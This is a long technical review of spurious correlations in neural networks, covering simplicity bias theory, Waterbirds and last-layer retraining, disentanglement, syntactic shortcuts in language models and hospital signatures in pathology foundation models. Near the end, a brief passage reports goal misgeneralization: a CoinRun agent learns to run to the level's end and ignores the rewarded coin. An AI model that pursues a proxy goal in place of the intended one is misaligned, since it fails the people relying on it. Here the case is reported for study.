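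Whitening needs no labels for the spurious feature because it treats every high-variance direction the same way, so it helps only if those directions are the spurious ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) gives a case where the better training procedure depends on the data. It compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure that adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, with Muon, a newer procedure that learns features more evenly. The images were digits with one added spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature and SGD's simplicity bias helped, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

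### Which feature grows first

The max-margin argument describes where training ends up. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) had studied what happens along the way and described a problem they called gradient starvation. Once the network can classify most examples confidently from one feature, little error remains, so it gets little signal for learning other features. Their remedy adds a penalty on large scores. Holstege and colleagues show that, for a linear model, the simplest form of this remedy amounts to logistic regression on whitened data with a penalty on the weights.

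Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, calculate how fast each feature starts to grow. Let $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ be the strengths of the core and spurious features, and $\alpha$ the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The initial rates are

$$R_c=\frac{\beta_c}{2},\qquad R_s=\frac{\beta_s\,(2\alpha-1)}{2}$$

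In the cow data $\alpha$ is 0.95, so $2\alpha-1$ is 0.9, and the network learns the ground faster than the shape if the ground is more than about 11% stronger. If only 75% of the animals stood on their usual ground, the ground would have to be more than twice as strong as the shape. When the network learns the spurious feature faster, its accuracy on the exceptions at first falls below chance.

Fazla and Hashemi observed the same order in a real network trained on Waterbirds, where the part of the score due to the background settled much sooner than the part due to the bird. But their proof covers only the start of training, and only very wide networks that behave like a linear model on fixed features. It doesn't show whether the core feature catches up.

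LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer ReLU network that learns its own features. The label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, are the same or different (the exclusive-or, or XOR, problem), so neither input alone predicts it. A third input agrees with the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, and all the others are random. SGD trains the network on fresh examples at every step.

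Early in training, both features grow by a roughly constant factor per step, but the shortcut's initial push is larger by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs, $d$, so the shortcut soon determines almost every answer. The examples that agree with it then have large margins and contribute exponentially less to each update, which almost stops the growth of the XOR feature.

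According to the theorem, as $d$ increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the rest. This happens with a training run long enough that a similar network would learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

The last step of the proof needs $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the exceptions must become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. With a fixed share of exceptions the outcome can differ. In simulations with 100 inputs, the XOR feature stayed suppressed when 10% of examples were exceptions, but with a larger share several neurons picked it up around step 500. LaBonte and Muthukumar explain this with the exceptions' pull on the shortcut, which stops growing when the network's confidence in it matches its actual accuracy, $1-\lambda$. In an idealised version with a single neuron, the XOR feature then grows at the rate

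$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.014 when 0.1% are, which is 20 times slower. In the idealised version, having few exceptions therefore delays learning the true feature but doesn't prevent it. A practical training run may well stop before the model learns that feature.

The network kept the shortcut even when it learned XOR, with some neurons encoding one feature and some the other. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had found in similar experiments that weights on the spurious feature persist after the network has confidently learned the core feature, and that retraining on more balanced data reduces them. If the features stay separate like this, the correlation is in the readout, and refitting the last layer should help.

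But *Freeze then Train* (2022) proves, for a simple model with unlimited data, that ordinary training is guaranteed to leave a usable core feature only when that feature is less noisy than the spurious one. That guarantee would not cover the earlier example of blurry photographs, where the ground was the more reliable feature.

### How much data it takes to give up a shortcut

Simplicity may not be the underlying reason networks favour shortcuts. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first learn the average difference between classes, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and then more complicated patterns. Early in training, language models similarly form a subnetwork that predicts each word from the one before. But *Position* also raises the possibility that networks learn whatever patterns are most frequent, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in the data people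 collect. A rare but simple shortcut would distinguish the two explanations, because networks would learn it early only if simplicity is the cause.

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. The best rule minimises the total length of its own description and the information needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose the ground rule, the shortcut, is right 95% of the time, while the shape rule is always right but takes 200 more bits to describe. Correcting the ground rule's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per photograph, so the shape rule gives the shorter total only after about 700 photographs.

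More data therefore helps when the shortcut is simple and the core feature is complex. Kasetty and colleagues also predict that when the unreliable cue is the complex one, a small dataset can protect the network, because there are too few examples to make that cue worth learning. Networks trained on their partly synthetic benchmark switched between features in the predicted order.

If the ground gives the right answer in every photograph, there are no mistakes to correct, so the shape rule never makes up for its extra 200 bits, however many photographs there are.

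### Features that no data can tell apart

If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on shape, a rule based on ground, and any mixture of the two give the same answer for every training photograph, so they have the same error. Adding photographs from the same source doesn't change this. The training method therefore determines which rule is learned, and no analysis of the labels can show that it was the wrong one.

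The same applies to the digits and vehicles. Both halves predict the label perfectly, so nothing in that dataset makes the digit spurious. The network's reliance on the digit reveals a bias in training, but calling it a mistake requires a decision from outside the data. The bias also depends on the procedure. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found networks that use the vehicle half when it treated the top-ranked components of a spectral analysis as the most important features.

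Imperfect correlations can be ambiguous too. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) describes data from two sources, with one number for how the core part relates to the label and another for the spurious part. The core number is 0.2 in both sources, while the spurious number is 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. Someone who knows each example's source can see that only the core relation is stable. Pooling the sources makes both numbers 0.2, and swapping the two parts then leaves the data unchanged. Two methods for guessing the sources from the pooled data guessed badly and did worse than ordinary training. *ZIN* (2022) proves that extra information cannot identify all the core features if it only restates the label.

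A method therefore needs sources that differ in the right way. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this difference as $\gamma$, which measures how far the average spurious feature, for given core features, varies from one source to another. When $\gamma$ is zero, the core features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. When $\gamma$ is positive and the sources together vary every spurious direction, the number of examples needed in one class of problems is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the number needed. Data from a few hospitals with very different scanners can therefore be more useful than data from many hospitals with similar ones.

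*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) likewise finds that data from different sources can resolve the ambiguity under certain conditions. These conditions exclude data in which spurious features exactly compensate for a core feature missing from the model.

Even when the data contain enough information to identify the core feature, finding it may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find the core feature from a manageable number of examples, but would take exponential time. Any fast method for finding it would also solve another problem that they assume to be hard. This result depends on that assumption and concerns the worst case. Their results on sample size assume linear relations and normally distributed data, so neither result settles what happens with an ordinary photograph collection.

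### Separate codes for features that occur together

Given labels for both features, one might train the network to store each in its own part of the representation, which is called disentanglement. A common method requires the two parts, or codes, to be statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. This requirement is wrong if the features themselves are correlated.

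The thousand photographs from earlier show why. In them, 475 of the 500 cows and 25 of the 500 camels stand on grass. Suppose one code gives the animal and the other gives the ground, both without error. Knowing that the first code is "cow" makes "grass" 95% likely instead of 50%, so the codes fail the test even though both are perfect. If the animal code stays correct, they can pass only if the ground code is "grass" equally often for cows and camels, which would make it wrong for at least 450 of the 1,000 photographs.

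Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove this in general. Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the features, $z_1$ and $z_2$ for their codes, and $I(a;b)$ for mutual information, which measures how much $a$ reveals about $b$ and is zero when they are independent. If $I(s_1;s_2)>0$, then forcing $I(z_1;z_2)=0$ means that at least one code must lose information about its own feature. They propose a different requirement:

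$$I(z_1;z_2\mid s_1)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(z_1;z_2\mid s_2)=0$$

The codes now have to be independent only among examples that share a value of one feature, such as all the cows. A perfect animal code is the same for all 500 cows, so it carries no information about the ground code, and the perfect pair passes. If the animal code is instead the sum of shape and ground, it fails, because its value among the cows depends on the ground: 2 on grass and 0 on sand.

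Funke and colleagues solved a linear case exactly. Two features were correlated at 0.8 in training and uncorrelated in the test, and the model estimated both from noisy measurements.

| Training requirement | Weight on own measurement | Weight on the other | Variance explained, training | Variance explained, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.81 | 0.14 | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy and independent codes | 1.07 | −0.46 | 69.8% | 65.0% |
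| Accuracy and conditionally independent codes | 1 | 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

A model trained only for accuracy uses the other measurement to compensate for noise in each estimate, which helps only while the correlation lasts. Requiring full independence makes the model subtract almost half of the other measurement from each estimate, which gives poor accuracy even on the training data. The conditional requirement lowers accuracy by one percentage point in training and does not lower it in the test.

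The proof that the conditional requirement recovers the true features covers only linear problems with normally distributed data, but an experiment on CelebA also favoured it. Funke and colleagues selected photographs so that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not, with a correlation of 0.8. An ordinary classifier failed on 49% of the men who were not smiling, while one trained with the conditional requirement failed on 25%. The method needs labels for the features, and someone has to decide beforehand which correlations the network should ignore.

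The conditional test also needs examples that break the correlation. If every cow stands on grass, the sum of shape and ground is 2 for all cows, so a thoroughly entangled code passes the test as easily as a perfectly disentangled one.

Labels that are too coarse cause another problem. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, consider a system that recognises walking and running from movement data. The label "walking" covers both strolls and brisk walks, and one user rarely walks briskly, so pace is correlated with the user's identity even within that label. Making the activity code independent of identity within the label can remove information about pace, which the system needs to tell a brisk walk from a run. Hu and Chen's method looks for subgroups such as strolls and brisk walks during training and enforces independence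 within each one. Across seven datasets, its accuracy was on average 7.8% higher than that of the best competing method. But if it puts strolls and brisk walks in the same subgroup, it can lose the information about pace again, which makes the subgroups harder to find in the next round.

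## Experiments that plant a correlation in the training data

Training data cannot always show which of two correlated features a network ought to use, but an experimenter who builds the correlation into the data knows which feature is the core one and can break the correlation at will. This helps determine whether a network that misclassifies a cow on sand as a camel has lost the cow's shape or still represents it but gives it too little weight, which a drop in accuracy alone does not show. Refitting the readout on balanced examples takes minutes and can correct the weighting, but a network that has lost the shape needs further training.

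### Birds on the wrong background

The standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues took the birds from a collection of photographs labeled with each bird's species and outline. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. The training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, and 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water. In the validation and test sets, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds.

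The ordinarily trained network got only 60.0% of the worst test group right, but it had classified every training picture correctly, including those 56, apparently by memorising the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after one pass through the data, accuracy in the worst test group was just 6.7%. Group DRO, a training method that keeps giving extra weight to the groups with the highest error, reached 86.0% when they stopped it equally early. Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture. It also changes the whole network, so its success does not show where in the network the correlation had been.

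### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether an ordinarily trained network still represents the bird. They replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. A network trained on the usual mixture, in which 95% of pictures follow the correlation, got 73.8% of the worst group right on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on grey ones. Another network, trained with no exceptions to the correlation, got only 38.4% on ordinary pictures but 94% on grey ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the correlation had only slightly reduced the other two networks' ability to recognise birds.

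Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting, replaces only the network's last layer. It fits the new layer by logistic regression on a balanced set, which contains every available picture from the smallest group and an equal number from each other group. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful activations to zero. They took the balanced pictures from the validation set because reusing training pictures worked less well. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced sets and averaged the weights.

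The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on four datasets.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | kind of bird | background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | blond hair | gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | how two sentences relate | negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | toxic comment | mention of a demographic group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

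Refitting only the last layer did about as well as Group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI. Of these datasets, only Waterbirds has a planted correlation. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points, as expected when a network stops using a cue that usually works. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the problem lies mainly in how the last layer weights the features, and much less in the features themselves.

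Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, reported similar gains without any labels for the spurious feature. Suppose most circles in the data are red and most stars purple. If colour is the stronger feature, a purple circle's activations lie closer to the average star's than to the average circle's. The method uses this to split each class into usual and unusual examples, then computes a new class average that weights the two groups equally. It learns to rescale the activations so that every example moves towards its class's new average, and refits the classifier. In the simplest version of their theory, with a spurious feature that is right 95% of the time, the split works only if that feature is at least about 5% stronger than the core feature. Worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 20% over ordinary training, although the layers that compute the features stayed frozen.

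### Was the bird there beforehand?

Following common practice, Kirichenko and colleagues trained their Waterbirds networks starting from a network that had already learned to classify ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose categories include dozens of kinds of bird. The bird features may have survived the planted correlation because the network had already learned them from ImageNet.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained the networks in their main experiments from random weights. On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer raised accuracy on the exceptions only from 67.4% to 73.3%, far below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported, though the networks and measures differ, so the comparison is loose. Methods that balanced the groups while training the whole network did only slightly better, at 75.0 to 76.7%. This suggests that a few thousand pictures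 are too few to learn bird features from scratch, whatever the backgrounds. If so, the low score is poor evidence that the correlation destroyed those features.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without pretraining on the kind of two-part image that Shah and colleagues had used to show extreme simplicity bias. The spurious feature was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the upper half. The lower half showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, and always matched the label. When the upper digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a refitted readout classified the lower half almost as well as a network trained without the digit.

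When the upper digit always matched, the original networks misclassified every image in the worst group. Refitting the readout on balanced images still gave high accuracy for the lower digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. In these experiments, the network failed to keep a usable core feature only when the correlation had no exceptions and the core feature was much harder to learn than the shortcut. The balanced images gave the refitted readout information about the right answer that the original training data lacked.

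### Where refitting falls short

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the method on Waterbirds with similar success, then tried it on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group for refitting and testing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

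| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Accuracy rose by more than 21 points in the worst group but fell by almost 17 on benign lesions without a patch. Patches probably explain little of this, because the ordinary network recognised malignant lesions equally often with and without one. More likely, the network had favoured "benign" because benign training images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one, and refitting on equal numbers made it classify more lesions as malignant.

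The refitted network also did better on malignant images with a patch than on those without. If it still associated patches with benign lesions, it should have done worse. It may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from photographed ones, in which case the experiment introduced a new shortcut.

Le and colleagues also examined individual neurons. The refitted readout gave zero weight to 96% of the connections for skin lesions and 65% for Waterbirds. Using maps of where in the picture each neuron responded, they found that some neurons responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and that the refitted readout ignored the patch neurons they examined. But it kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when it was alone and to the patch when one was present. A readout can only scale a neuron's whole output, so it can't keep the response to the lesion and remove the response to the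 patch. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the result may not extend to other datasets.

Chew and Wang trace this kind of mixing to an averaging step before the network's last layer. Many image networks produce one grid per detector, recording how strongly it responds at each position in the image, and then average each grid into a single number. Suppose a detector gives 4 for a truck in the lower half of an image and 4 for a digit "1" in the upper half, and 0 otherwise. A truck below a "0" averages to (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and a car below a "1" averages to (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The average therefore no longer distinguishes the two features, which were separate in the grid.

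To measure the mixing, Chew and Wang replaced one half of an image with the same half of another image and recorded how much the output changed. If $E_{\text{core}}$ is the change from replacing the core half and $E_{\text{spu}}$ the change from replacing the spurious half, the network's reliance on the core feature is the average over images of

$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{spu}}}$$

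A network trained with digits that did not predict the label scored 95.6%, about the highest score to expect. Ordinary training on correlated images gave 69.9%. Refitting the last layer raised this to 81.6%, and retraining the last convolutional layer as well raised it to 85.7%. Chew and Wang then replaced the plain average with a weighted one, using an attention mechanism that learned from the balanced set which positions mattered in each image. This raised the score to 95.2%, so the layers below the average had kept the two features separate.

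The gain in accuracy was smaller. On six datasets, the weighted average improved accuracy on the exceptions by 1.2 to 4.0 points over refitting alone. It barely helped with coloured digits, where the core feature (shape) and the spurious one (colour) occupy the same pixels.

A network can also discard information before its last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted a new classifier on selected features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, froze a trained network's weights and learned which connections to remove, without using labels for the spurious feature. They first clustered images by the last layer's input, because ordinary training tends to group images by spurious features there. They then kept the connections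 that bring images of the same class together across clusters. They report the best worst-group accuracy among methods that don't use spurious-feature labels, and conclude that the full network contains a smaller one that relies only on the core features.

Results from Kirichenko and colleagues point to the same limit. An ordinary ImageNet network followed shape 21.4% of the time on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Refitting the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. A new last layer could use some of the shape information, but much of the preference for texture seems to lie in the earlier layers.

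### When there are only eight exceptions

Refitting requires examples that break the correlation. The Waterbirds validation set has hundreds of them, but Delzer and Bender tested several correction methods with far fewer. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the versions where the spurious feature matched the label 98% of the time in both classes, each group of exceptions had 8 training and 2 validation pictures. Even if refitting used the training pictures, a balanced set would hold only 32 of them, while the last layer of the network they used has 512 inputs. With two validation pictures in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, which makes it hard to choose between versions of a model.

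They found that methods based on explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than refitting and Group DRO. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It alters a picture until the network's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the correct label has changed too. If only the background has changed, the original label is still correct, and the method adds the altered picture to the training set with that label. These added pictures are exceptions to the correlation that the training set lacked.

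In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but experiments can use a model that already gives the right answers instead. Bender also helped invent the method, so a test by another group would be useful. Refitting could have failed because there were too few examples, so the result does not show that the networks had lost their core features.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A successful refit shows that a readout can recover a feature, but not how the network computes it. For example, one set of neurons might detect waterbirds on water and another waterbirds on land. A readout refit on balanced data could add the two together and score well on both backgrounds, but neither set would necessarily respond to a waterbird on snow.

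In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that standard training tends to produce networks of this kind. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They describe a representation as fractured when the network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, and as entangled when mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. For example, changing the hair colour in a generated picture might also change the foliage behind it.

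Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting an inner neuron's activation at every pixel produces another picture, which shows how the neuron responds to every possible input.

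Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one or more parents from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the parents' connections, and occasionally added neurons, to make the next generation. There was no target picture, and one line of descent happened to lead to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel using gradient descent, and its output looks identical to the original.

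In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons show irregular patches, and the left and right sides do not match until the final output.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could alter the height of the mouth or make one eye wink, but the picture remained a skull. In the copy, changing a weight distorted the skull and almost always broke its symmetry. They chose examples that showed each network at its best and also published the rest.

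One objection is that the copy might be just as orderly, but along directions that combine several neurons. To test this, the researchers looked at the activations along other directions and changed the weights along random ones. The copy still looked disordered, while the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder pictures, and when the copies used only ReLU neurons.

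These results show that two networks can produce the same output for every input and still respond very differently to changes in their weights. The cause of the difference is less certain. Human visitors had guided the evolved network through many earlier pictures, and its ancestors' pictures were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls. The copy was trained only on the finished picture, and nothing in that training rewarded using one mechanism for both sides. Kumar and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, when set to match a fixed picture, produced much larger networks than visitors had. This suggests that training towards a fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

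The experiment also contains no correlation shift. The copy trained on every input it would ever receive, so the experiment alters the weights instead of presenting unfamiliar data. A network that breaks when its weights are altered may plausibly also break on unfamiliar data, but the experiment does not test this.

For large language models, the evidence is mostly behavioural. In three trials each, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but failed at the same task with words. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's hand with one. These failures could come from separate mechanisms for each kind of material or from a single mechanism that is less reliable on unusual material.

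Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of models' internals. A network trained on Othello moves tracked the board partly through many narrow rules, some specific to one position. A Claude model added 36 and 59 partly with an approximate rule for numbers of about that size. This is better evidence of fracture, but a collection of narrow rules can still cover many cases. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing whether training on many skulls instead of one would lead a network to represent symmetry once.

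### Sentence patterns that give away the subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, planted a correlation between a sentence's grammar and its subject area. They took OLMo-2, a family of open language models already trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained it further on facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two names through a relation such as country, birthplace, occupation or genre. Each relation had its own sentence pattern, defined by the order of parts of speech.

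For example, a sentence about a country might read that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. Shaib and colleagues kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the relation. The training set had 21,606 examples covering 17 relations.

They then tested five variants of each prompt. One kept the training wording, three replaced words with synonyms, antonyms, or random words with the same parts of speech, and one kept the meaning but changed the grammar. Each pair of names appeared with its own relation's pattern in the in-domain test and with the pattern of a relation from another area in the cross-domain test. For example, a city and its country could appear in the sentence for genres. The table shows how well the instruction-tuned models predicted the second name, with in-domain results first. The examples are simpler than the actual test sentences.

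| Variant | Example | 1B parameters | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
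| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

In the first three variants, the wrong pattern lowered the score by 0.37 to 0.54. Larger models were no more resistant. The 13B model scored highest on paraphrases in-domain, but its score on them also fell the most, by 0.34, in the cross-domain test. In-domain, the models did about as well with antonyms as with synonyms, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that grammar can override meaning. The low scores for random words show that the pattern alone was not enough.

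The cross-domain drop is strong evidence that the models had learned to associate patterns with subject areas, but weaker evidence that they made a mistake. The wording was so vague that the pattern was often the only clue to which of several facts about Paris the sentence called for. A model that saw a pattern used only for genres in training has some reason to expect a genre when the pattern appears again, but the test counts only the country as correct.

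Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained further, using tasks from a public collection of instructions. OLMo-2-7B's score on the synonym variant fell with patterns from other tasks, from 0.85 to 0.48 when judging the sentiment of short messages and from 0.61 to 0.46 when judging whether one sentence followed from another. Llama-4-Maverick, a larger model from Meta, lost no more than 0.04 on any variant of the sentence-pair task. Its in-domain scores on the sentiment task were 0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50, all multiples of one sixth. This suggests very few test items, so its large drops on some variants of that task are weak evidence.

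The best-known example of a planted correlation in a system that acts is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022). The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps through computer-generated levels and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still cleared obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The original rewards could not have corrected this, because reaching the end had always meant reaching the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. The agent's behaviour alone does not show whether its network represented the coin but gave it little weight, or hardly represented it at all.

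### From pasted backgrounds to natural ones

On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% when backgrounds were balanced in training, 73.8% when 95% of training birds appeared on their usual background, and 38.4% when all of them did. All three training sets had the same kinds of birds and scenes, so the correlation must have caused most of the decline.

Natural correlations can be much weaker than planted ones, which tend to hold for 95% or 98% of examples. One of Delzer and Bender's datasets contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a network has to classify as resting or growing. The core feature is the number of cell layers, and the spurious feature is size. About 83% of the resting follicles are small, and about 80% of the growing ones are large.

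Size is also harder to separate from the core feature than a background is. Follicles get larger as they develop, so size is partly a result of what the network should detect, and cutting a follicle out and pasting it elsewhere doesn't change its size. In CelebA, gender involves the beard, hairstyle and chin shape, among other features. Delzer and Bender expected gender to be harder for networks to exploit than a simple watermark, and an automatic tool was also worse at finding the groups. Chew and Wang's weighted average requires the two features to be at least partly in different places, which Waterbirds guarantees by design.

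Waterbirds also has a balanced validation set, which most of these methods use to choose their settings. Sagawa and colleagues point out that they could provide one only because they made the pictures themselves. A hospital with natural data would usually have to choose settings using data with the same imbalance as its training set.

Even datasets built to contain a known correlation have features that researchers do not control. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labelled as waterbirds in the dataset are really landbirds. It also changed the mix of species within the smallest group between training and testing, while keeping the bird and background labels the same, and most methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. In a similar test with coloured digits, last-layer refitting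 did much worse because the refitted readout also depended on the mixture within each group.

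## Observations of systems trained on natural data

Hospital images naturally contain correlations between an image's appearance and disease, because each hospital has its own scanners, staining chemicals and mix of patients, and some hospitals treat far more cases of a given disease than others. Researchers noticed the problem with the pneumonia network from its errors at new hospitals, while more recent studies examine the representation directly. Many of these studies cover foundation models, large networks that a developer trains once, usually without labels, and that other people reuse by fitting a small readout for each task. If such a network encodes the hospital more strongly than the disease, every readout fitted on it may have the same weakness.

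### Tissue slides that reveal the hospital

To diagnose cancer, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it and scans it. Working with ten foundation models for such scans, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured whether the representations group images by disease or by origin. They took 2,000 small patches of tissue from a public collection, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar activations, then counted how many shared its cancer type, $y$, and how many shared its centre, $c$. The ratio of the two totals is their robustness index:

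$$R_{50}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{50}\mathbf 1(y_j=y_i)}{\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{50}\mathbf 1(c_j=c_i)}$$

Here $i$ runs over all patches, $j$ runs over the neighbours of each, and $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If, on average, 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. In this collection, two random patches have the same 21% chance of sharing a cancer type as of sharing a centre. A network that encoded neither would therefore also score about 1, so the index needs to be read alongside accuracy.

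A logistic regression fitted on Phikon-v2's activations identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. The one model whose activations were much less predictive of the centre (69%) was also poor at cancer type (49%). De Jong and colleagues ask whether the better models owe their accuracy on cancer type to information about the centre. That information can't account for much of the accuracy here, because guessing the cancer type from the centre alone would be correct 25% of the time, no better than always guessing breast cancer. Better models may instead capture more of everything in the image, including the stain.

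A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a patch the most common cancer type among its most similar patches, so its errors can be traced to particular neighbours. For breast and colon cancer, which all five centres supplied, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for an error should come from the patch's own centre if the centre made no difference. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the patch's own centre. The classifier was mistaking breast tissue for colon tissue, or the reverse, because the two samples came from the same centre.

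This connects the representation to particular mistakes, but the test is harsh. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares whole representations and cannot learn to ignore some directions, whereas a fitted readout can give them little weight. The test also included no unfamiliar hospital, since the same five centres supplied both the reference patches and the patches to classify.

In June 2026 a larger group, including de Jong, published the PathoROB benchmark, with about 100,000 patches from 34 centres. According to BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutes involved, all 20 foundation models tested had robustness deficits, and a probe could identify the hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

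### What "hospital" stands for

Phikon-v2 does worst on one part of PathoROB, a set of lymph-node images from five Dutch centres, some with breast cancer metastases and some without. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, clustered the network's activations without using any labels, then measured how well the clusters matched the known labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters scored 0.46 for the centre an image came from and 0.00 for the presence of cancer.

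The activations varied most along a direction that also separated the images by source. The whitening experiments showed that readouts tend to rely more on high-variance directions.

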